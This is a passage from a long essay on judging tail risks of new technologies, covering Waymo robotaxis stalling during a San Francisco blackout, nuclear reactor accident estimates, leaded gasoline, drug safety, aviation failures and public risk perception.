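The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked well enough at first. As the blackout continued into the evening, the cars met more dark signals and sent more requests, which overloaded the remote workers, according to The Voice of San Francisco's account of a city hearing. Cars waiting for an answer stood in the street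 and added to the traffic jams. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the street could mean moving them in a particular order. Waymo suspended service that evening, told its cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. (The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars there.) Video played at the hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one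 case emergency personnel waited 53 minutes for an answer, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. Waymo told state regulators that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Yet the same cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. One car tested at one dark intersection would probably have passed. The cars failed together because they all depended on the same remote workers.

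Such a system can break down suddenly when cars ask for help more often. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, who take a minute to answer each request and so can answer 1,200 an hour. If each car asks for help after every hour of driving, the workers can keep up and hardly any cars wait. If each car asks three times as often, after every 20 minutes of driving, requests arrive faster than the workers can answer them. Each car then gets an answer only once every 50 minutes. It drives for 20 of those minutes and waits for the other 30, so about 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

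Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Asking before crossing is probably the safer choice for a single car, but it was not for a thousand cars in a blackout. In practice, only a large fleet in a large outage could reveal this, and the fleet's crash rate would not have shown it.

### Repairing every car at once

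Shared software also lets a company correct a fault in every car. After the blackout, Waymo began sending all its cars an update that gives them information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

But a repair removes only the cause that someone has found. The blackout update did not stop cars from running out of charge in San Francisco's holiday traffic the following July. Some repairs also fail, as Waymo's first one for school buses did.

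The operator can also take every car off the road. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on November 18, 2026. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that it stopped again in San Francisco on November 23, this time before the next storms arrived. Nobody can recall all human drivers before a storm, so this ability is an advantage while robotaxis are a small part of a city's traffic. If machines did most of the driving, the same decision would leave most people without transport, perhaps when they needed to escape a flood.

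### Are human errors correlated too?

Human drivers don't fail independently either. When a road freezes, everyone on it is more likely to crash. In February 2021, ice on a highway in Fort Worth, Texas, led to a pileup of more than 130 vehicles that killed six people. Many people drink on the same holidays and drive home at the same hour. San Francisco's power outage also left human drivers without traffic signals, and Waymo blames most of the gridlock on the outage. Replacing people with machines would remove some shared causes of failure, such as alcohol, and leave others, such as ice. It would also add new ones, such as a faulty update or an overloaded help desk.

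Shared causes of failure can probably make a bad day much worse, relative to an ordinary one, for machines than for human drivers. About 100 people die on American roads on an average day. If their deaths were independent, the daily number would typically vary by about 10. Holidays and storms make it vary more, but a day with twice the usual toll would be extraordinary. Ice covers only part of the country, and most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone. But a faulty update could reach every car in the country within hours. The second fleet in the table had about 100 times as many failures on the bad day as on the average day.

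That doesn't by itself make the machines more dangerous overall. As in the worked example, the overall danger depends on how often such a day comes and how many people die when it does. No driverless fleet has yet had a shared failure that killed many people. The blackout shows that stalls are strongly correlated across cars, but nobody knows how strong the correlation is for deaths.

A city could start to narrow this down by comparing how much the daily numbers of crashes and stoppages vary for the fleet and for human drivers on the same streets. If failures are independent, the variance of the daily count is about equal to the average. In the example with ρ = 0.01, it is 31 times the average. Police records already allow this calculation for human crashes, though not for stalled cars. For the fleet, the company would have to publish daily figures, including stoppages that hurt nobody. In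 early January 2026, Waymo was still not saying how many of its cars had stalled in the blackout.

Daily counts can look normal for years before a single cause affects many cars at once, so the city would also need to know what the cars share, including remote workers, mobile networks, chargers, maps and software releases. The company could test what happens when each of these fails or when every car needs it at once. For example, it could send its remote workers simulated requests from a thousand cars within ten minutes and measure how long the last car waits. The company could have run such a test without foreseeing a substation fire.

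## How well the tail risks of established technologies are known

Few people ask for tests like this of a technology they already use. They tend to assume that they know the worst it can do, because they have lived with it for so long. The worked example makes the same assumption, since its established technology kills 100 people a year and never has a catastrophe. If the old technology also had a yearly chance q of an event that kills 5,000, the two would be equally safe at

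p = 1.6% + q

Each additional percentage point of tail risk in the old technology raises the tail risk acceptable in the new one by a percentage point, so the council has to estimate q as well as p. Long use provides some evidence about q, but less than one might think.

### What survival is evidence of

The *Lindy effect* is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. Nassim Taleb's example is a book that has been in print for forty years, which one can expect to stay in print for another forty. Taleb took this as a sign that such things are robust. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows that it can also come from ignorance alone. If a machine's failure rate is constant and we initially consider every rate equally likely, Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a machine that has lasted T years a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years, and so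 an even chance of lasting another T. Our estimate improves because we have more evidence about the machine, whose actual failure rate has stayed the same.

Under the rule, the estimated risk falls as a technology's clean record gets longer. The chance of a first catastrophe in the next year is 17% after five clean years and 2% after fifty. But 2% is still more than the 1.6% that would cancel the new technology's advantage in the worked example, so a council that knew nothing else about the machine couldn't conclude from fifty clean years that its risk was low enough.

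Usually people know more about a thing than its age. The astrophysicist Richard Gott predicted how much longer Broadway plays would run from their age alone, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within his range. But the range was very wide, from 1/39 of a play's age to 39 times its age. The same reasoning would give a 90-year-old an even chance of living another 90 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* argues that Gott's rule strictly holds only for someone who doesn't know the thing's present age, so it is useless for prediction. Ord views the rule more favorably as a first guess, but agrees that better information should replace it.

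The Lindy effect also concerns how long a technology lasts rather than how safe it is. A technology survives as long as people find it useful or profitable, even if it is harmful, as cigarettes have for well over a century. Its survival is therefore evidence only against harms that would have made people give it up. For less obvious harms, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely somebody was to notice them. Suppose a council thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology does some serious hidden harm, and fifty years of use have revealed none. If those fifty years had a 95% chance of exposing the harm, the probability that it exists falls to about 1%. If they had only a 10% chance, it falls to about 18%.

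### Fifty years of leaded gasoline

American companies began selling gasoline with a lead additive in 1923 because the additive stopped engines from knocking. The next year, several workers who made it died of lead poisoning. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then examined garage workers and drivers. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer use might cause chronic illness and asked for further research. By the early 1970s American cars were burning more than 200,000 tons of lead a year, far more than the committee had been able to study.

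Lead damages children's brains, typically lowering IQ by a few points, which no parent or doctor can see in a single child. It was in everybody's air, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the amount of lead doctors considered normal in Americans was about 100 times the natural level. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues found lower IQs among children with more lead in their baby teeth. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure, mainly from gasoline, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 per person.

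For decades the fuel seemed to have a good record with the public. More years of the same record were very little evidence that it was safe, because a fuel that harmed children in this way would have produced much the same record. The harm was happening all the time, so it was not a tail risk, but people failed to count it. In the worked example, a similar failure would mean that the council was wrong about the 100 yearly deaths, not just about q.

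A good record can also go out of date. People have been driving for more than a century, yet American drivers killed about 4,300 pedestrians in 2010 and 7,522 in 2022. Larger vehicles, phones and faster roads may all have contributed, but researchers haven't settled how much each matters.

### What reactor engineers predicted

Nuclear engineers published their probabilities before the accidents happened, so we can compare their estimates with what happened. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

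Eighteen years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) tried to calculate the risk. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people, who used *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a disaster back to combinations of smaller failures. Engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, so they can combine those rates into a probability for the disaster. The team calculated that a given reactor's core had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. It also estimated that an American had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in an accident at any of 100 reactors, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer.

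American reactors of this type had then run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so nearly all the confidence in the much lower figure came from the fault trees. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. An outside review praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated this uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

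Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in the commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident rescued the 1975 report's reputation. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident.

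The 1975 rate looks much too low compared with the world's record. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight commercial reactors whose fuel melted significantly in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. At the 1975 rate, the expected number would be 0.76, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 700,000. Three of the eight melted at Fukushima in Japan after the same tsunami in 2011. If those three count as one accident, the total is six, and the chance of six or more would still be only about 1 in 7,000.

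Other counts show a smaller gap between observed and predicted cases. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) found three to five cases, though three could be due to chance. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would predict about one.

But Rasmussen's team had studied American water-cooled reactors, and several of the eight, including Chernobyl's, had quite different designs. American commercial reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be 22%. The estimate may therefore have been about right for American water-cooled reactors but too low for reactors in general.

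Fukushima also shows how a fault tree can go wrong. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju points out that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once, just as a fire can disable all the safety valves in a factory hall. The 1975 study considered tsunamis but judged the risk negligible because designers had to allow for the largest expected waves.

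Westinghouse puts the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at about 1 in 2 million per year. Raju thinks the accident record rules out such low figures. It does for reactors that have already run, but a new design could be safer. The manufacturer would have to show that its fault trees no longer omit events like the tsunami that flooded Fukushima.

### Learning from near misses

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) draws more information from the operating record by including near misses. When a plant loses a backup system, for example, analysts estimate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. They add up these chances and divide by the years of reactor operation to estimate the rate of core damage. Ten events in 100 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, would give a rate of 1 in 10,000 per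 reactor-year.

By this method, the rate for American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000. When an old technology becomes much safer, its lifetime average overstates the present danger. But the method depends on the same kind of plant model as the original forecasts. The paper reports that the US regulator's models failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010.

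### How bad the worst accident could be

Even a good estimate of how often reactors melt says little about how much damage the worst meltdown would do. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared the costs of 175 nuclear accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. The costs roughly follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is proportional to

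x^(−α)

with α between 0.5 and 0.6. If α is 0.55, an accident has to become only 3.5 times rarer to be ten times as expensive. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 2.8 times as much to the expected cost as the step before it, and the total grows without limit.

Real damage does have a limit, but nobody knows where it is. In the preprint of the same paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) assumed different limits and calculated the average cost of nuclear accidents that cause more than $20 million in damage. The average is $1.5 billion if nothing can be worse than Fukushima, $5.4 billion if an accident could be ten times as bad, and $20 billion if it could be a hundred times as bad. So the expected cost depends mostly on accidents that haven't happened, even though nuclear power has been in commercial use for more than half a century.

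The three researchers also found that the cost of a typical accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, while the tail became heavier. In the published paper, they estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, compared with every 50 years in the preprint. Spencer Wheatley, the lead author, called the risk "extremely high" in a statement from the University of Sussex.

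Some nuclear specialists reject this kind of forecast because every reactor is different and operators change their plants after each accident. The preprint argues that insurers' customers also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. This argument is reasonable for accidents of ordinary size but weaker for the tail, where there are few cases. Raju, who distrusts the industry's figures, also thinks the record is too limited to give a reliable frequency.

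Wheatley's later work makes nuclear accidents look less expensive. The 2018 paper assumes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage and an average cost to society of $100 billion. For a reactor that produces 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the expected cost is $10 million a year, or a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The paper estimates that this is close to the cost of accidents from wind and solar power and several times lower than that from fossil fuels. The two results are compatible, because even an enormous loss can be small per unit of electricity if it is rare enough. But the $100 billion is an average from a heavy-tailed distribution, so it could easily be several times too low.

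### Harm that appears after approval

New medicines provide a base rate for harms that careful testing misses. Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. They reported in 2017 that 71 (32%) later had a safety event, which meant a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind) or a public safety notice. Half of the first events came more than 4.2 years after approval.

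About a third of the 222 turned out to have a harm worth announcing, but only three, little more than 1%, left the market for safety reasons. A council that uses medicine as a guide should therefore expect to discover harms from new technologies after allowing them, in some cases years later, and to keep most of the technologies it allows.

Less testing before approval seems to leave more to discover afterwards. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that associate faster approvals with more safety events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure isn't directly comparable with Downing's 32%, because it includes milder warnings. Only two of the 52 drugs were withdrawn for safety. Patients with advanced cancer may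 also reasonably accept more uncertainty than people with a mild illness.

Drugs also show how much a clean record lowers the estimated risk. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which a drug had a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, with half of the new warnings appearing in the first seven. If half of the total risk falls in those seven years, a new drug has about a 1.5% chance per year of a new boxed warning or withdrawal, while one that has been clean for seven years has about a 0.6% chance. This is the effect Ord describes, and it gives a patient some reason to prefer the older of two otherwise equally good drugs.

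The risk doesn't fall to zero, though. Aspirin had been on sale for more than 80 years when the FDA required a warning in 1986 about Reye's syndrome, an often fatal illness in children who take aspirin for flu or chickenpox. Doctors had missed the connection partly because the syndrome is rare and the children were already sick with viral infections.

### The Space Shuttle and the 737 MAX

The people who work most closely with a machine sometimes know its tail risk fairly well even when the people in charge do not. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implies that NASA could have launched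 a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The probability of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was.

Before Challenger was lost, 24 shuttle missions had returned safely, which by itself excludes only loss rates above about 1 in 8. On some of those flights, hot gas had also eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Feynman thought NASA officials had treated this erosion as a sign of resilience, and he compared their reasoning to taking comfort from the first safe shot in Russian roulette. The erosion was evidence of danger, even though the flights succeeded. NASA seems to have made the same mistake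 before it lost Columbia, whose wing had been damaged by a piece of insulating foam. The blog post *Feynman's Challenger appendix* describes managers dismissing engineers' concerns about shedding foam as they had dismissed concerns about the O-rings. Anyone who cites a long record without disasters should therefore say how many of those years included a close call.

A product with a trusted name can also have new risks when its design changes. Boeing's 737 had carried passengers since 1968, but the 737 MAX, introduced in 2017, had larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

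The Boeing 737 MAX had made roughly half a million flights by the time of its second fatal crash, or one fatal crash per 250,000 flights. The previous generation of 737s had about one per 5 million. If the MAX had been equally safe, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in that many flights would have been about 1 in 200.

Boeing had certified the MAX as a variant of the existing plane, and pilots who already flew the 737 needed only a short computer course that didn't mention MCAS. Half a century of flights was good evidence about the parts that stayed the same, but it couldn't show what the new software would do. Pooling the miles of different Waymo releases raises the same doubt. A council should therefore ask which parts of an established technology are old.

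### Comparing nuclear power with coal

A fair comparison has to use the same unit of benefit for both technologies. Coal generates nearly four times as much of the world's electricity as nuclear power, so Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* divides deaths by electricity generated. Robeco's *Atomic collision* quotes a version of the results with 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal and 0.03 for nuclear, which makes coal about 800 times as deadly for the same amount of electricity.

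A comparison also has to include the same kinds of harm on both sides. Olano notes in *Which power sources are most deadly?* that the coal figure covers air pollution and accidents but not climate change. The nuclear figure includes roughly 2,300 deaths that followed the evacuation around Fukushima, but only a few hundred from Chernobyl. Estimates of the cancers Chernobyl will eventually cause run as high as 60,000. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so using the highest estimate would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour.

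Coal's death toll should include delayed deaths from warming if nuclear power's includes delayed cancers. The economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted will cause one additional death by 2100. A coal plant emits about a million tonnes per terawatt-hour, enough to cause more than 200 additional deaths by that estimate. The estimate assumes about 4°C of warming and is very uncertain, but even a tenth of it would nearly double coal's death rate.

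However, the usual death rate for coal may be too high for modern plants. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) takes its fossil fuel rates from a 2007 study, and many plants have installed better filters since then. Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that pollution from American coal plants killed about 43,000 older people a year between 1999 and 2007, but 1,600 in 2020. Dividing by the electricity those plants generated gives about 22 deaths per terawatt-hour in the earlier period and about 2 in 2020.

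Both technologies should also get the same allowance for disasters that nobody has seen. In 1982 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories estimated that the worst accident at an American reactor, in the worst weather, could kill about 140,000 people, including later cancer deaths. Regulators consider this far too pessimistic, which makes it useful as an upper limit. No such accident has happened in 100,000 terawatt-hours, so by the rule of three its rate is below 3 per 100,000. At that rate, it would add about 4 deaths per terawatt-hour. The same allowance for an unknown disaster of the same size adds only about 1 for coal, because coal plants have produced roughly three times as much electricity without one. (Coal smoke has caused smaller disasters. The London smog of December 1952 killed at least 4,000 people, though much of the smoke came from household fires.)

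The result should be a range instead of a single number.

| Deaths per terawatt-hour | Nuclear | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Usual figure | 0.03 | 24.6 |
| Low estimate | 0.03 | 2 |
| High estimate, with delayed deaths | 0.6 | About 250 |
| Further allowance for an unseen disaster | Up to 4 | Up to 1 |

Nuclear power remains safer than ordinary coal power under all of these assumptions. The ranges overlap only if one assumes an extremely bad tail for nuclear power, compares it with well-filtered coal plants and leaves out climate effects. Someone who thinks that civilian reactors help countries build nuclear weapons would have to add another large and uncertain number to the risk of nuclear power.

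A council can also ask how bad the tail would have to be to change the answer. The world's reactors produce about 2,800 terawatt-hours a year. They would be as deadly as ordinary coal if an accident killed 140,000 people every two years, which the record clearly excludes. They would be as deadly as well-filtered coal if such an accident happened about every 24 years. The record alone can't exclude that, because reactors have so far produced only about 36 years' worth of electricity at today's output. If such accidents did happen about every 24 years, there would still be a 22% chance of having seen none so far.

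The frequency of meltdowns helps settle the matter. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have a meltdown of any severity about every 23 years, so nearly every meltdown would have to be the worst case. At the much higher historical rate in Raju's count, about one in six meltdowns would have to be. None of the eight meltdowns so far killed anywhere near 140,000 people, even on the highest estimate for Chernobyl.

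## Whether public fear of a new technology is an error or a reason

Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, yet many people are more afraid of reactors. They may be wrong about the death rates, or they may care about things those rates don't measure, such as whether anyone asked for their consent or whether the plant's owners tell the truth. A council should correct residents' mistakes with information, but it may need to change its plan if they raise a good objection.

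### What people dread

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk people accept from the risks they already live with. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial and error, so that present death rates show what people will tolerate. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electric power. But people can accept a risk only if they know about it and could refuse it, and Americans lived with leaded gasoline for fifty years without knowing that it harmed children.

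In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated their study with 83 Americans recruited online. Participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns, on nine scales, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how well scientists understand it.

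Two factors explained most of the differences between hazards in both studies. One is *dread risk*, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for new hazards with delayed effects that neither scientists nor the people exposed understand well. Involuntariness was correlated with unfamiliarity in the 1978 study, but with dread in later work. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the ranking of the 30 hazards had hardly changed in almost 40 years, while dread had become more important. In a 1987 article, Slovic placed nuclear reactor accidents near the extreme on both factors.

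These studies mostly compare average ratings across hazards, which makes the two factors seem to explain more than they do. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that they explain only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. He also suspected that people may dread a hazard because they think it risky, not the other way round.

Laypeople feared nuclear power because of the deaths it might cause in a disastrous year, not in a typical one. In a study that Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1979, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items. Yet they expected it to kill fewer people in a typical year than any other item. For a disastrous year, many of them expected more than 10,000 deaths. In the worked example's terms, they knew that the 20 was small and were afraid of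 the 5,000p. Experts, whose ratings followed yearly deaths much more closely, ranked nuclear power 20th. The laypeople may have overestimated the tail, but they were right to consider it separately.

People also do not always demand the largest improvement where they see the most risk. Participants in the repeat study rated nuclear power riskier than motor vehicles, but said nuclear power would have to be about 2.5 times safer and motor vehicles 5 to 8 times safer.

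### How much safer the machine has to be

In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 61% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and only 13% would trust one. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure how safe such cars would have to be. They showed 499 people in China various levels of road risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked some whether each was acceptable for human drivers and others whether it was acceptable for self-driving cars. For the same share of people to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

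Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found much the same in South Korea, where people wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers for deaths and 4 times as safe for injuries. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe, enough to meet the injury standard already. There have been too few deaths to tell whether they meet the standard for deaths.

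Human drivers don't meet the public's standards either. Half of the Korean participants would accept no more than about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but the actual figure was 8.5. In China the actual risk was about 90 times what half the participants would accept. People give these answers and still drive, so a council shouldn't treat the answers as limits. The ratio between the risk people accept from machines and the risk they accept from human drivers is more informative, because the wish for very low risk lowers both numbers.

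In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans how safe a driverless taxi would have to be for them to ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver, the threshold in RAND's model. Half of the 1,745 participants answered the same question about a human Uber driver with a known safety record. More people would accept the human than the driverless taxi when both were 75% or 90% safer than average, but there was no reliable difference at 10% or 50%. Much of the resistance to a slightly better machine therefore seems to be resistance to letting anyone else drive unless they are very good.

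### Drivers who think they are better than average

Bonnefon's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* reports that 93% of participants thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver. Their median estimate was that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they do.

That last figure is possible, because a few drunk and reckless drivers can raise the average crash rate well above everyone else's. But the participants can't all be right about how much safer they are. Their mean answer was 63%, so on average they put their own crash rate at 37% of the average, when the mean for a representative group should be near 100%. Part of this gap arose because people couldn't say they were worse than average. But when the researchers asked another group to rank themselves among American drivers, more than 80% put themselves in the better half, and 5% gave themselves the top score.

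People compare self-driving cars with their own driving. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found that most American drivers in an online sample wanted a self-driving car to be safer than their own driving before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one or allow them on public roads.

Only the first two of these demands make sense, even if the drivers are as good as they think. Someone who really is 66% safer than average would be worse off in a self-driving car that is only 50% safer. But most of the cars around that person have average drivers, and the roads would be safer if those drivers switched. A good driver can refuse to ride in a self-driving car and still want the council to permit it. Overconfidence is therefore a poor reason for a ban, though it helps predict how many people will use the cars. If self-driving cars that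 are 10% safer replaced only 11% of driving, they would prevent about 1% of crashes.

Real passengers may be less demanding than people answering a hypothetical question. Waymo's mileage more than doubled in the nine months to June 2026, which would have been unlikely if people refused to ride. But its riders chose the service, so their behavior doesn't show what everyone else would do.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tests whether bad human driving makes machines more popular, using a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 Americans from August 2024. Participants rated six local problems, including speeding and drunk driving, and said whether AI would be better or worse than a person at driving someone somewhere.

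Among people with the same general attitude to AI, those who saw more serious problems rated AI drivers slightly higher. But people who saw more serious problems also tended to be less enthusiastic about AI in general, which offset most of that increase. On a four-point scale, each unit of concern was associated with a direct rise of 0.037 and a fall of 0.025 through general attitude to AI, and the total was too small to distinguish from zero. The survey measured how serious people thought the problems were, not whether driving had got worse, and a single survey can't establish cause. Rafe and Das also warn that a small unmeasured influence could account for the negative effect. Still, a council shouldn't count on people supporting robotaxis because their streets are dangerous.

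### Do people forgive machines less?

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015 for a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does at least as well as a person. In several of their experiments, participants could earn money by accurately forecasting how well business students would do. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human forecaster, often themselves. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even after seeing it beat the human. When each made mistakes, participants lost confidence in the model more quickly than in the human.

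Later experiments show that this isn't a general dislike of machines. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. One task was to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph. This preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment.

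Driverless cars have most of the features that put people off. Passengers can't adjust how the car drives, they could often drive themselves instead, and they have seen videos of the cars' mistakes.

There is also a good reason to react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's. If a person drives past a stopped school bus, we learn almost nothing about the next driver. When a Waymo did so in 2025, every driverless car in the fleet had the same fault, so it is reasonable to ask what caused an error before deciding whether it matters. This doesn't excuse the participants in the 2015 experiments, who had already seen the model's record on the task and gave up money by avoiding it.

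### When fear costs lives

Sunstein thinks that strong emotion often leads to *probability neglect*, in which people focus on a terrible outcome and hardly consider how likely it is. He cites a 2001 experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 for a 1% chance of the loss and $18 for a 99% chance.

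Residents who reacted this way to the worked example would feel much the same about a 0.1% chance of 5,000 deaths as about a 5% chance, even though the new technology is a quarter as dangerous as the old one at 0.1% and nearly three times as dangerous at 5%. *Risk within reason* (1990), by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, argues more broadly that society puts too much effort into reducing unlikely but vivid dangers and the hard-to-estimate risks of new technologies, and too little into reducing voluntary risks such as driving and diet.

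The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to estimate how many people died because of one such fear. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. He compared fatal crashes with those of previous years and calculated in 2004 that about 350 extra people had died on the roads in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of people aboard the four hijacked planes. He later put the total at about 1,500 for the first twelve months.

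Some of those deaths may have had causes other than a fear of flying. Jenny Su and colleagues reported in 2009 that the increase in traffic deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks. They also found signs of more drunk and drugged driving there, and attributed the pattern to stress. Some travellers may have avoided airports because of the new security queues. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier later found that driving increased most near New York and in states with good roads for long trips, which suggests that both fear and opportunity played a part. Fear of flying plausibly increased traffic deaths, but the figure of 1,500 is much less certain than it sounds.

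A traveller in October 2001 also couldn't know whether more attacks were coming. But Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on that scale would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as dangerous as driving the same distance. Some travellers may have expected attacks that often for a few weeks, but each month without one made this harder to believe.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its reactors and utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that this led to at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which hold 28% of the population. Scaling that up to the whole country gives about 4,600 deaths, twice the roughly 2,300 that followed the evacuation.

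The comparison depends on the scaling, since the unscaled estimate of 1,280 is less than 2,300. The effect of prices is also hard to separate from other changes after the disaster. For example, Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that official campaigns to save electricity led to many deaths in hot weather. On the other hand, the estimate of 4,600 leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

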